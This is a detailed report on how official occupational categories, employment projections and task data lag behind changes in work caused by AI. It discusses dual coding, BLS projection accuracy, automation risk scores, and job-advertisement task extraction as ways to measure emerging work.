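An analyst comparing 2027 with 2032 would then see real changes in employment mixed with changes in definitions. The remedy is dual coding, in which coders classify the same job descriptions under both the old and the new list. Because the people and their answers are the same, any difference between the counts comes from the coding.

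Suppose the 2028 list includes an occupation for people who evaluate AI output, like Ruth at the insurer. Coders take 1,000 records from 2028, already coded to the 2018 list, and code them again:

| Code on the 2018 list | Records | Same occupation on the new list | AI output evaluators on the new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters | 500 | 460 | 40 |
| Software testers | 300 | 240 | 60 |
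| Computer Occupations, All Other | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 130 |

If a survey of the same size a year later uses only the new list and finds 437 adjusters, their number appears to have fallen by 12.6 percent from 500. Dual coding shows that 40 of the 63 missing adjusters were only reclassified, so the real fall is from 460 to 437, or 5 percent. The table also shows which occupations the evaluators came from, which neither list could show alone.

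Deming and colleagues used a related method for their long history of occupations in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*. According to the data appendix, they had records from the 2000 census with both older and newer codes. Where one old category matched several new ones, they divided it in the proportions found in those records. Both sets of codes came from the census's own coding rather than a second reading of people's answers, so the method could not catch mistakes in the original codes.

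Fixed proportions would be especially misleading for AI. In the example, 8 percent of people coded as adjusters in 2028 are evaluators. Applying that share to 2020 would count thousands of adjusters as AI evaluators before ChatGPT existed. Agencies would need to dual-code answers from several years, perhaps every year from 2022 to 2028, to see when the new work began to grow. They could also use the results to test whether official figures had missed gains from AI, because the results would show how many people were already doing the new jobs under the old codes.

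The samples would have to be fairly large. With 500 adjusters, the 8 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2,800 adjusters for each year, assuming a simple random sample. Agencies could limit the cost by choosing the occupations most likely to contain AI work, and they would not need new interviews if they had kept the original answers.

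A second coder should also classify some of the records using the same list as the first. If two coders using one list classify 5 percent of adjusters differently, an 8 percent difference between the lists may be partly ordinary coding error. The Census Bureau's double coding of 1970 records shows that the basic method is practical, and this time the agencies could plan it before the new list takes effect.

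## How have forecasts built on fixed categories fared?

Official US employment projections usually get the direction right for broad groups of occupations. For detailed occupations, they have been only slightly more accurate than assuming that each one keeps its share of employment. The best-known misses came mostly from wrong assumptions about demand or the speed of adoption, and outdated categories explain little of them. But nobody can project employment in an occupation that has no code, and each revision of the categories makes old projections harder to check.

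### From industries to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes new ten-year projections every year. Its methods handbook, BLS's *Employment Projections*, describes a process that starts with the labor force and the whole economy and works down to employment in each industry. BLS then divides each industry's jobs among occupations using staffing patterns, the share of each occupation in an industry's employment:

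E = Σ(N × p)

BLS projects the number of employees in an occupation by multiplying each industry's projected employment by the occupation's projected share of that industry's employment, then adding the results across all industries. It projects self-employed workers separately and adds them to the total.

The current shares come from the employer survey. BLS economists then read articles, interview experts and study past data for reasons to change a share. For example, a task might move to another occupation, to a contractor or to a machine. The method can therefore account for tasks that move, if the economists expect the move.

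Suppose the insurance industry has 100,000 jobs in 2025 and BLS projects 104,000 for 2035. An economist expects AI to cut claims adjusters' share of the industry's jobs from 30 to 24 percent.

| | Share, 2025 | Jobs, 2025 | Share, 2035 | Jobs, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjusters | 30% | 30,000 | 24% | 24,960 |
| Customer service representatives | 20% | 20,000 | 21.7% | 22,583 |
| All other occupations | 50% | 50,000 | 54.3% | 56,457 |
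| Total | 100% | 100,000 | 100% | 104,000 |

The economist changed only the adjusters' share, but the other shares rose because the shares must add up to 100 percent. Customer service representatives appear to gain 2,583 jobs, although the industry's growth accounts for only 800 of them. BLS reviews the rescaled shares to catch unintended changes like this one.

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 30,000 adjusters mainly evaluate letters drafted by a language model, as Ruth does, and that their number will grow to 5,000. These evaluators have no occupational code of their own, so the survey doesn't provide the share that the formula needs for them. The projection of 24,960 adjusters could be exactly right even if the number of ordinary adjusters fell 31 percent, from 29,000 to 19,960, while the number of evaluators grew fivefold.

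A new occupational code does not help forecasts immediately, because the projections use the employer survey's list of occupations. While the survey was moving from the 2010 list to the 2018 list, BLS based its projections on the survey's hybrid of the two.

### AI in the 2025–35 projections

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, shows total employment rising from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. That is 3.5 percent growth, compared with 10.9 percent in the previous decade.

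AI affects both parts of the formula. It raises projected employment in some industries because BLS expects more demand for electricity, data centers and AI consulting. BLS projects that the industry that includes data centers will grow by 25.1 percent, or 120,400 jobs, and that professional, scientific and technical services will add 926,700 jobs. AI also changes the projected staffing patterns, mostly in computing, media, business, sales, office and legal work. BLS expects office and administrative support employment to fall by 4.0 percent, partly because of older trends, and computer and mathematical employment to grow by 7.3 percent.

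According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau generally makes such adjustments "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change". Otherwise it assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace, although it acknowledges that AI could speed up that progress.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, illustrate this approach with photographic process workers. Digital cameras were already replacing film in the early 2000s, so BLS projected that employment in the occupation would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, even though past data did not yet show a decline. BLS was right to make this adjustment, but employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times the projected decline.

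Customer service may be a current example of the same problem. In its 2023–33 projections, BLS expected the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5.0 percent over ten years. The employer survey then showed a fall of 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025 alone. The two figures differ slightly in coverage, and employment could recover, but the projected decline already looks small.

BLS has good reason to be cautious, since job losses from new technology have usually taken longer than technologists expected. If it had projected every predicted loss, it would have steered people away from occupations that kept growing. But its caution also means that it tends to underestimate large changes. BLS says its methods are not designed for extremely rapid structural change, which is a serious weakness if AI causes such change.

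### Where past projections went wrong

A projection can be wrong about the industry, about the staffing pattern or about both. Suppose that by 2035 the insurance industry has 112,000 jobs and adjusters hold 27 percent of them. There are then 30,240 adjusters, 5,280 more than BLS projected in the example:

- Industry error: 8,000 × 0.24 = 1,920
- Staffing error: 104,000 × 0.03 = 3,120
- Both together: 8,000 × 0.03 = 240

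If a new occupation list had moved 2,000 adjusters to another code, the official count would be 28,240 and the error would appear to be only 3,280. Reclassification can also make an accurate projection look wrong.

Some of BLS's industry employment projections for 2014–24 were far off, and a better list of occupations would not have prevented the errors. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* compares the projections with actual employment. BLS projected 4.8 million jobs in transportation and warehousing, but there were 6.7 million. It projected 924,000 in mining, but there were 586,000. It was much closer on health care and social assistance, where its projection was 3 percent too low.

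Staffing errors have often come from excessive caution. Alpert and Auyer (2003), in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*, identify staffing patterns as the main source of error in that period, chiefly because the projections were too conservative. The effects of office computers were also difficult to project. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* reports that in 1984 BLS analysts correctly expected word processors to reduce the use of typists but underestimated the decline. They also expected computerized equipment to slow the growth of clerical work generally, but Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, found that several large clerical occupations grew faster than projected.

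BLS judges its projections overall by comparing them with a naïve model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. In BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, the errors in the shares of detailed occupations add up to 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for the naïve model. Half of each total is the share of employment placed in the wrong occupation, so BLS misplaced 9.8 percent and the naïve model 10.6 percent. BLS's error was about 7 percent smaller than the naïve model's for detailed occupations and about 17 percent smaller for the 22 major groups.

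The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) reports worse results at the state level, based on projected and actual growth from 2014 to 2024 for 647 occupations in 36 states. The national projections had a correlation of only 0.23 with actual growth and an average error of 28.2 percentage points. Projections that extended each occupation's growth from the previous five years were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.04 and an average error of 34.7 points.

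In this test, official projections added some information beyond past growth, which qualifies Massenkoff and McCrory's claim that they have added little to simple extrapolation. The projections were still poor guides to individual occupations in individual states. The study included only occupations whose codes had stayed the same, so reclassification cannot explain the errors. Some of the error comes from sampling error in the state data and from local differences that national projections are not designed to capture.

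### How new lists affect the score

Changes to the list of occupations have repeatedly made projections hard to evaluate. In a note introducing Bishop and Carter's *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warned that a 1983 change of codes would make its 1990 projections extremely difficult to check. BLS left occupations out of *Evaluation of BLS employment, labor force and macroeconomic projections* (2015), which covered projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010. After the smaller revision of 2010, BLS could not compare 81 of the 840 occupations in its 2004–14 projections.

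The method of handling changed codes can also affect the score. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected the right direction for 77 percent of major groups in 2012–22, according to an earlier edition of its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, and for 86 percent in 2014–24. The Cleveland Fed attributes the higher figure to a change in the scoring method. For 2012–22, BLS kept only occupations whose old and new codes matched one to one. For 2014–24, it mapped all occupations from one list to the other. The number of detailed occupations in the comparison rose from 748 to 820.

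There are only 22 major groups, so the difference between 77 and 86 percent is two groups. Including every occupation is still the better method, because new kinds of work are probably most common in the occupations whose codes changed. But the result then depends on how well the mapping fits.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

In 2017 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They put about 47 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 0.7. Like exposure scores, these probabilities are not forecasts of job losses, though people have often treated them that way.

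*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compares the scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. It covers only 70 of the 702 occupations, chosen from those with the highest and lowest scores in Microsoft's study of Copilot use. The medians in this table come from the rounded changes listed in the paper for each occupation.

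| Risk in 2017 | Occupations | Occupations that shrank | Average change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% |

The low-risk occupations did best, which gives the scores some support. But half of them shrank, and the moderate group did worse than the high-risk group. The averages also give a tiny occupation the same weight as a huge one. Employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131 percent. Without that occupation, the high-risk group's average would be a fall of about 6 percent, the same as the moderate group's.

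Some scores look good in hindsight. Telemarketers, with a 0.99 probability of automation, lost 51 percent of their jobs, and switchboard operators, at 0.96, lost 47 percent. Other scores depended on assumptions about technology that proved wrong. Frey and Osborne expected computers to find creative work difficult and gave writers and authors a probability of only 0.038, but writing is now among the work that AI helps with most. They gave roofers 0.90, but language models can do very little of a roofer's work. Employment grew by about 5 percent both for writers and authors and for roofers.

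Outdated categories limited this test more than they caused the forecasting errors. Broady and colleagues began in 2019 because starting earlier would have spanned the change from the 2010 to the 2018 list and left fewer matching occupations. They also had to use one score for all college teachers, even though teachers of economics, business and library science are listed as separate occupations. The pandemic is a larger problem because it disrupted employment in many occupations for reasons unrelated to automation.

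The same paper shows that employment grew by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by 1 percent where it was least applicable. So up to 2024, high exposure had not led to a general loss of jobs. This is weak evidence about later years, because AI has become far more capable since.

### Truck drivers and nuclear technicians

A 2017 report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) assumed that companies would adopt driverless trucks quickly and projected that the United States and Europe would lose more than 4 million truck-driving jobs by 2030. Brookings notes that these losses have not occurred so far. BLS judged the effects of driverless trucks too uncertain to include. Employment of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, according to Machovec and colleagues.

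BLS was right about driverless trucks but underestimated the number of drivers. In every state the Cleveland Fed studied, driver employment grew much faster between 2014 and 2024 than the state had projected, by more than 15 percentage points on average. This fits the large error for transportation and warehousing as a whole. BLS misjudged demand, not adoption as the OECD report had. The occupation code stayed the same, so reclassification caused neither error.

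In August 2025 BLS projected that employment of nuclear technicians would fall by 8 percent from 2024 to 2034, but a year later it projected growth of 1 percent from 2025 to 2035. Brookings points to record private investment in advanced reactors, deals by Google and Amazon to power data centers with small reactors, and federal support for nuclear energy. Job advertisements for nuclear technicians rose by about 68 percent in 2025.

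Demand and policy probably caused this revision, since the occupation already had its own code. Nobody can yet say which projection was more accurate. Advertisements may exaggerate the change, because companies sometimes advertise for projects they later cancel.

Categories could matter more for other nuclear jobs. Manufacturers plan to build small reactors in factories, so much of the early hiring may be for welders and machinists at firms that also supply other industries. Official data would count these workers, but an analyst who looked only at the nuclear power industry would miss them. A new occupation list would not solve this problem, because it comes from the industry codes.

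### Do the projections confirm the exposure scores?

Massenkoff and McCrory compared Anthropic's observed exposure scores with BLS's projections for 2024–34. For every 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Computer programmers have an exposure of 75 percent, so the pattern implies that their employment will grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than employment in an occupation with no exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory see "some validation" in the agreement with what they call "independently derived estimates".

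The estimates are not fully independent, because BLS's projections and Anthropic's measure both draw on the Eloundou ratings. BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster about the same 2024–34 projections, explains that staff used published exposure scores to decide which occupations to study for effects of AI, starting with scores by Felten and others and later switching to the Eloundou ratings. They then adjusted the projections for some of those occupations.

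There is a good argument that this overlap has little effect. Massenkoff and McCrory found no correlation between projected growth and the Eloundou ratings alone. They should have found one if BLS had simply lowered its projections wherever those ratings were high. BLS used the scores only to choose what to study, and it sometimes concluded that AI would increase demand, as with software developers.

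But the overlap could still contribute to the pattern. BLS economists looked hardest for AI effects in occupations with high scores, and they considered evidence such as the use of chatbots in customer service. Claude's usage data reflect some of the same activity. Older trends could also produce the pattern, since programmer employment was falling long before ChatGPT. The agreement shows that two groups of researchers have similar expectations, but it is not evidence that AI has reduced employment, because neither measure tracks what happened to jobs.

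Researchers could separate these explanations in two ways. They could use BLS's published table of the factors behind its projections to exclude occupations for which AI is listed, then repeat the comparison. If the relationship disappeared, BLS's AI adjustments would probably explain it. They could also compare the exposure scores with projections BLS made before ChatGPT's release. A similar relationship in those projections would suggest that older trends explain it.

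The comparison will probably become less independent. The new BLS exposure categories draw partly on Anthropic's measure. If the bureau's economists use them to choose which occupations to study, Anthropic's scores will influence the projections that researchers might later use to validate those scores.

### How to score forecasts after 2028

By the time anyone can check the 2025–35 projections, the employer survey will be using the 2028 list of occupations. Forecasters should therefore record which list they used, any occupations they combined, and the dates of the task data and exposure scores they used. They should also give a target year and say whether they are predicting a number of jobs, a share of employment or only the direction of change. Publishing industry totals and staffing patterns separately would let others see which part was wrong.

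Suppose the 2035 survey finds 19,960 claims adjusters and 8,000 people in a new occupation for evaluators of AI output. The earlier projection of 24,960 adjusters is 25 percent higher than the survey's count, but it would be exactly right if dual coding of the 2035 answers showed that 5,000 of the evaluators would have been adjusters under the old list.

The method BLS used for 2014–24 could produce a different result, because it divided some occupations according to their past employment. If only 40 percent of evaluators would have been coded as adjusters in 2028, using that ratio would return 3,200 people to the old category instead of 5,000, and the projection would look 1,800 too high. BLS would need dual coding both in the year the list changes and in the year it is checking.

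BLS could publish one accuracy score for occupations whose definitions did not change and another for all occupations after mapping old categories to new ones. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the result depended on the mapping. BLS could also report how many people worked in occupations missing from the old list. Forecasters could not have projected those jobs separately, so this number would measure the limits of the list rather than the forecasters' skill.

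The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) advises users to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of projected changes than to the precise figures, so the scores should cover direction and relative size. BLS could also keep a version of each projection without its AI adjustments. Comparing the two versions with actual employment in 2035 would show whether the adjustments made the projections more accurate.

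## Which sources can show changing tasks before the categories catch up?

Job advertisements have the broadest coverage of any fast source on tasks. They can show within weeks that employers have started to ask for different work, but not whether anyone is doing it. Payroll and wage records show who has a job and what it pays, but little about the work. An early measure of changing tasks therefore needs to combine at least one source that describes the work with another that counts the workers.

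### Six faster sources

| Source | What it shows | How soon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Tasks and skills that employers ask for | Within days | Existing staff, and jobs filled by referral or promotion |
| Online worker profiles | Job titles and moves that people report | Whenever people update them | People without profiles, and most tasks |
| Payroll records | Employment, pay and often job titles | Monthly | Other payroll companies' clients, most freelancers, and tasks |
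| AI usage logs | What people ask one AI product to do | Almost at once, for its owner | Other products, work done without AI, and hours |
| Employer surveys on AI | Whether a business uses AI | Every two weeks to once a year | Usually, which workers use it and for what |
| State wage records | Each employee's pay and employer | After four to six months | Independent contractors, tasks and, in most states, occupation |

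Small additions could make the wage records much more useful. Employers report each employee's pay to the state every quarter, and the Census Bureau links the reports so that researchers can follow a person from one employer to the next. According to Beech, the linked file includes industry but not occupation. A growing number of states now collect details such as job titles, hours and work location. If every state did so, an analyst could check whether programmers who disappeared from the official count had become developers at the same firm.

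Online profiles can reveal groups of workers who have no official occupational code, such as the technicians in drug factories whom Brookings counted. But people choose their own titles and update them irregularly, and some may add "AI" to a title to impress recruiters.

Private companies own the profiles, most payroll files and the usage logs, and they can withdraw access or change their methods. Suppose Claude's usage logs show fewer requests for letters next year. People may be writing fewer letters with AI, or they may have switched to a tool in their email program. Anthropic could also have changed the model that sorts conversations into tasks. It could check for this by re-sorting a fixed set of old conversations with each new model.

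Commercial collections of job ads have similar problems. A University of Virginia team compared one of them, Lightcast, with the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit collection. Meisenbacher and colleagues report that Lightcast had 24 percent more ads for the same region and period, but 29 percent of its ads were duplicates, versus 6 percent in the NLx. With duplicates removed from both, Lightcast would have had about 6 percent fewer ads than the NLx.

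### O\*NET tasks in American advertisements

Meisenbacher and colleagues built free software that finds O\*NET's tasks in job ads, and ran it on more than 155 million NLx ads from 2015 to 2025. An employers' association and the state workforce agencies run the NLx together, and more than 300,000 employers supply it. The software works in four steps:

1. A small language model, trained on about 150,000 labeled examples, picks out the sentences that describe a task.
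2. A second model turns each sentence, and each of O\*NET's roughly 20,000 task statements, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software finds the closest task statement and keeps the match if the two score at least 0.90 for similarity, where 1 is identical.
4. A separate tool assigns an occupation code from the job title, so that researchers can total the tasks by month, occupation, industry and state.

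The researchers chose the 0.90 cutoff after checking a small sample by hand. In that sample, 7 of the 165 matches above the cutoff were wrong, compared with 65 of the 90 below it. They later had three large language models judge samples from another 213,000 ads, and estimated from those judgments that 85 percent of the matches above the cutoff are right, but that the method finds only 56 percent of the tasks it should.

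The software misses 44 percent of tasks, which could distort trends if the kinds it misses change over time. Employers are likely to describe new work in words that differ from O\*NET's, so the software may miss the most tasks where work is changing fastest. Like Anthropic's matching of conversations, it also can't identify a task that is absent from O\*NET's list.

One result shows why researchers need to read the matched sentences. The task "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" grew from 0.6 percent of task matches in 2015 to 6.0 percent in 2025, while similar tasks about assigning work to staff or employees hardly grew. Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that companies may be moving toward project teams or outsourcing. But in the paper's own example, the software finds this task in an ad for a coffee-shop barista, who would have no project personnel. Some of the growth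 may therefore come from vague phrases about teamwork. Reading a few hundred matched sentences from each year would show how much.

The occupation codes are less reliable than the tasks. The researchers tested the codes on visa applications, in which employers state both a job title and a code. The tool chose the employer's six-digit code for 47 percent of applications and the right major group for 72 percent. No tool could match every employer's code, because employers give the same title different codes. O\*NET lists "data analyst" under nine occupations, for example, and the tool assigns every data analyst to Financial Quantitative Analysts. If more database specialists adopted that title, the tasks of financial quantitative analysts would appear to change.

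The ads also do not represent the workforce. Across major occupation groups, the correlation between share of ads and share of employment was only 0.54 in 2024. Managers and computer workers are overrepresented in the ads, and the excess of managers has grown. Estimates of national trends from the ads therefore need to be weighted using official employment data, which rely on the official occupational categories.

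### A vocabulary built from Chinese advertisements

Chen, Fang and colleagues avoided a fixed list by building one from employers' own words. They collected 752.6 million ads that appeared on five Chinese recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. Removing repeated text left 116 million different descriptions, which they processed as follows:

1. A language model extracted short phrases from a sample of 2.31 million descriptions, which produced 7.3 million different task phrases.
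2. Software grouped similar phrases, and a language model judged about 520,000 doubtful pairs. The entry for "maintain client relationships" now covers 797 wordings, while "equipment maintenance" and "client maintenance" remain separate.
3. Five language models wrote search patterns for each entry, and the researchers kept the set that best reproduced the extracted phrases.
4. One workstation searched all the descriptions with these patterns, which takes a few hours.

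The resulting catalog has 44,479 tasks and a separate list of 20,721 requirements, such as licenses and experience. Separating the two matters because an employer can demand a higher qualification without changing the job. Using a model to judge the doubtful pairs cost only about 3,300 yuan (less than $500) because it compared phrases instead of reading every ad. The data would cost far more for anyone without the researchers' agreements with the recruitment sites.

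The researchers tested the pattern search on descriptions they had not used to choose the patterns. Task frequencies from the search had a correlation of 0.80 with those from the language model's extraction, so the cheaper search reproduces the model's results fairly well. The correlation doesn't establish that the extraction was accurate, because no person checked the extracted tasks against the ads.

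Chinese job ads also cover the workforce unevenly. Agriculture employed about a fifth of workers in the 2020 census but has almost no ads, and the two largest classes of city have 55 percent of ads but 20 percent of employment. The number of ads grew from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because the collection expanded, so the researchers compare shares within each site instead of raw totals.

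Researchers found that the occupations most exposed to language models made up a shrinking share of job advertisements between late 2023 and early 2026, while the mix of tasks within occupations did not shift away from exposed work. When one broad category of tasks scored 0.1 higher for exposure than another, its share of all task mentions fell by about 7 percent more because employers advertised less for the occupations that involve those tasks. Changes in the mix of tasks within occupations accounted for only about 0.1 percent.

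The Chinese result seems to conflict with older American and European evidence that most change happens within occupations, but it covers only change related to AI exposure, over little more than two years, in 697 broad categories of task. Employers may also be reusing old descriptions. Chen, Fang and colleagues add that an economic downturn could have produced the same pattern, so the result does not show that AI caused the shift.

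The system is designed to measure the share of each month's newly extracted phrases that match nothing in the catalog, which is its most useful feature for tracking new work. If that share keeps rising, the researchers rebuild the catalog and search all the old ads again, so a newly recognized task immediately has a history back to 2022. They label each version of the catalog and keep the old versions available so that others can reproduce earlier results. New jargon for old work could also raise the share, so people would still have to read the unmatched phrases.

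### Do some employers get ahead of the official lists?

If certain employers regularly ask for skills before O\*NET recognizes them, an agency could watch those employers' job ads. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, looked for such employers among Chinese listed companies, using 14 million ads from 2018 to 2022. They measured each company's AI capability by its AI patent applications, giving older ones less weight.

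They matched the ads to ESCO, a European Commission catalog with 13,939 skills. They also used the similarity of wording to link each O\*NET occupation's tasks to ESCO skills, once with the 2018 task list and once with the 2022 list. An occupation's "forward-looking" skills are:

F = B₂₀₂₂ \ B₂₀₁₈

Here B is the set of skills linked to the occupation in each year, and the backslash means "but not in". Suppose the 2022 tasks for dietitians were linked to managing digital health records and the 2018 tasks were not. A company that asked dietitians for that skill in 2019 would be ahead of the list.

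A company with 150 more AI patents than another, a typical difference in the sample, asked for about 1.2 more forward-looking skills per occupation each year. This evidence supports the claim that companies with more AI patents were ahead of O\*NET, but not Chen, Sun and Yuan's broader conclusion that AI helps companies anticipate changes in work. O\*NET can take years to update an occupation, so a skill that it added by 2022 may have been common long before 2018.

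The size of the effect is also doubtful. According to the paper, each additional patent raises the forward-looking share of skills outside the 2018 list by 0.0085. At that rate, 150 patents would raise the share by 1.28, but a share cannot exceed 1 unless it is measured in percent.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers used differences in how often patent examiners approve applications. But they applied this test to the total number of skills in the ads, not to the forward-looking skills. Examiner leniency also affects which patents a company is granted, while the paper measures AI capability by counting applications.

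The data also end as ChatGPT was coming out. Still, the same method could give O\*NET a list of candidate skills for experts to review. The paper offers some evidence that this would be worthwhile, since 46 percent of the occupations with a one-to-one match had at least some change in their O\*NET tasks between 2018 and 2022.

### Why an advertisement does not show what a worker does

Employers write job ads before the new worker starts, so ads can miss later changes in the job. Ruth's insurer gave her new duties when she already worked there as a claims adjuster, so it never advertised them. If the insurer now hires another adjuster, it may reuse a 2021 ad that doesn't mention AI, and that ad wouldn't accurately describe the new adjuster's work either.

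The number of ads is also a poor guide to the number of jobs. According to a 2024 analysis cited by Beech, employers never intended to fill 18 to 22 percent of online listings. Other ads each represent many hires. A quarter of NLx ads stay up for more than 90 days, often because the employer is always recruiting for the same role, and 20 ads have stayed up for 16 years.

Job ads also leave out tasks that everyone knows the job involves and include things that are not part of the job. In O\*NET, firefighters rate rescuing people from burning buildings and accidents as their most important task. In job ads for firefighters, the closest equivalent is the sixth most common task, behind cleaning and maintaining the fire station. The 15 most common tasks in the ads also include interviewing and hiring applicants, probably because the ads describe the interview applicants will face.

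AI may now be changing the wording of job ads. American ads became noticeably easier to read after November 2022, and Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that recruiters had begun to write them with language models. If a model added standard duties to every ad, the task counts would change even if the jobs stayed the same.

A follow-up survey could measure how closely job ads match the work people do. Researchers could ask perhaps 1,000 people, six months after they were hired, which of the advertised tasks they do, which other tasks they do, and which they give to AI. Repeating the survey each year would show whether the match was getting better or worse.

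### Keeping the original words

The simplest way to protect old series is to store what people and employers wrote along with the occupation code. Coders could then apply a new list of occupations to old answers, as Australia plans to do, and also continue the old series.

The visa test shows that job titles alone would not be enough. States that add titles to their wage records could also ask employers for one sentence about each person's duties. Employers would object to writing this for every employee each quarter, so states could require it only when someone is hired or changes title. That would mean less work for employers but would miss people like Ruth, whose duties changed before her title did. A title, an employer and a town together can identify a person, so agencies would have to keep the text confidential and release only totals.

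An archive also needs secure funding. America's Job Bank, an online jobs site that the Labor Department supported, opened in 1995 and had more than 2.2 million postings a month by the time it closed in 2007. Its archive of ads was destroyed after the funding ended, and Meisenbacher and colleagues could not recover the text through freedom of information requests. Those ads covered most of the years when web developers had no occupation code, so researchers could have used them to trace how the occupation began.

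Recoding also creates a problem, because better software will change old figures. Agencies could keep the published series fixed and release the recoded one under a version number. They could also use a form of dual coding, running both the old and new software, to show how much of a revision came from the change in software.

### An experimental series for emerging work

An agency could also publish experimental counts of perhaps 20 emerging groups of workers while still counting those workers under existing codes. This would leave the official totals unchanged, as would adding extra digits to a six-digit code. Job ads and unmatched phrases could suggest which groups to include, and the agency would count them by surveying workers or employers.

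Sample size is the main obstacle. The Current Population Survey reaches roughly one household in 2,200, so a group of 50,000 people would have about 23 members in a month's sample, with a margin of error of about 40 percent in either direction. Pooling months would reduce that margin, but by less than if each month's sample were new, because the survey interviews the same households several times. The employer survey is much larger but omits the self-employed.

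Some of the groups would also turn out to be fads, which is one reason the SOC committee waits. The agency could limit this problem by removing any group whose numbers are not steady by a set date, which would not affect the official series. Journalists and politicians might still treat the experimental figures as official, so each figure should come with its margin of error.

### Asking workers the same questions every year

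Only workers can report that they have stopped doing a task or now check a machine's version of it. A yearly survey could ask people in occupations heavily exposed to AI who did each task last week: the worker, an AI system, both together, a colleague or nobody. It would repeat a fixed core of tasks so that results can be compared across years, and leave space for workers to add new ones.

Suppose the share of lawyers who write their own first drafts falls from 60 to 50 percent. A survey would need to interview about 390 lawyers each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Covering 20 occupations this way would require 7,800 interviews a year, which would take 1,950 hours of workers' time at 15 minutes each.

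Finding willing respondents would be harder. If 48 percent of the chosen workers answered, as in O\*NET's recent surveys, the agency would have to approach about 16,000, after persuading employers to take part. Interviewing the same people each year would allow a smaller sample, but some would drop out or change jobs. Workers who use AI without permission may hide it, so the survey should reach them at home rather than through their employer.

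### Describing activities separately from occupations

O\*NET attaches each task to an occupation, which makes it awkward to follow a task that moves between occupations. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) arranged work activities in a tree independent of occupations. They used a language model to split O\*NET's tasks into verb-object pairs. For example, "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three activities.

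The process produced 40,825 pairs, but only 15,989 different ones, because many tasks contain the same activities. The researchers then grouped the activities using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and edited the result by hand. The resulting tree has three main branches: acting on information, acting on physical objects and interacting with others.

Such a tree would help measure the change at the company whose managers took over some of their assistants' drafting. A record organized by activity would show that human drafting fell from 4,000 to 1,600 hours a week and that managers did 37.5 percent of the remaining hours. Those figures would be the same whether the company kept its assistants, dismissed some or gave them new titles.

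The tree contains no data on hours, so a survey would have to collect them. Cai and colleagues used the tree to classify 13,275 AI applications and found that 92 percent fell within 6.8 percent of the activities. The classification shows which products developers offer, but it does not measure how much people use them or separate products that replace a worker from those that assist one.

The tree also has O\*NET's gaps, because it starts from the tasks in the November 2024 release. Grouping activities requires judgment. For instance, WordNet classifies typing as a kind of writing, but the editors moved it because people also type numbers and code. If later editors moved more activities, totals for the broader groups would change. Storing the original description of each activity would let researchers regroup old data, as with job titles.

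### What US agencies have begun

The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI in two surveys, the frequent Business Trends and Outlook Survey and the Annual Business Survey. Beech finds that federal questions on AI adoption are often limited to yes or no, differ from survey to survey and are not linked to data on what happens to workers. On a yes-or-no question, a company that uses AI for one advertisement may count the same as one that has reorganized its whole claims department around it.

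Improving a survey question can also make its results harder to compare over time. The first survey's question originally covered AI used to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 the bureau widened it to AI used in any business function. The new question covers office work better, but a rise in reported AI use between the two versions does not necessarily mean that more businesses adopted it. The bureau could measure the effect of the new wording by asking a random part of the sample both versions for a few months.

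The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department. The hub would work with the statistical agencies and produce regular analyses of AI's effects on workers and scenarios for larger and smaller effects. The plan also called for the agencies to use data they already collect, including the Census Bureau's business survey. Using existing data is quicker than starting a new survey, but none of those data show which tasks workers have handed to AI. The department's separate request for ideas on modernizing O\*NET could lead to better task data.

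Outside the statistical agencies, the NLx has let researchers use its job ads since 2021. It also combines the ads with a federal survey of about 16,000 workplaces to estimate monthly job openings. In November 2024, a federal advisory council on workforce information recommended strengthening the NLx and standardizing data from job ads.

The Census Bureau holds both businesses' answers about AI and the linked wage records, so it could join the two without asking businesses anything new. It could then compare hiring, pay and departures at businesses that adopted AI with those at similar businesses that did not. In states that collect job titles, it could also see which jobs changed. Businesses that adopt AI may already be growing faster or cutting costs before they adopt it, so the comparison would have to start several years before adoption.
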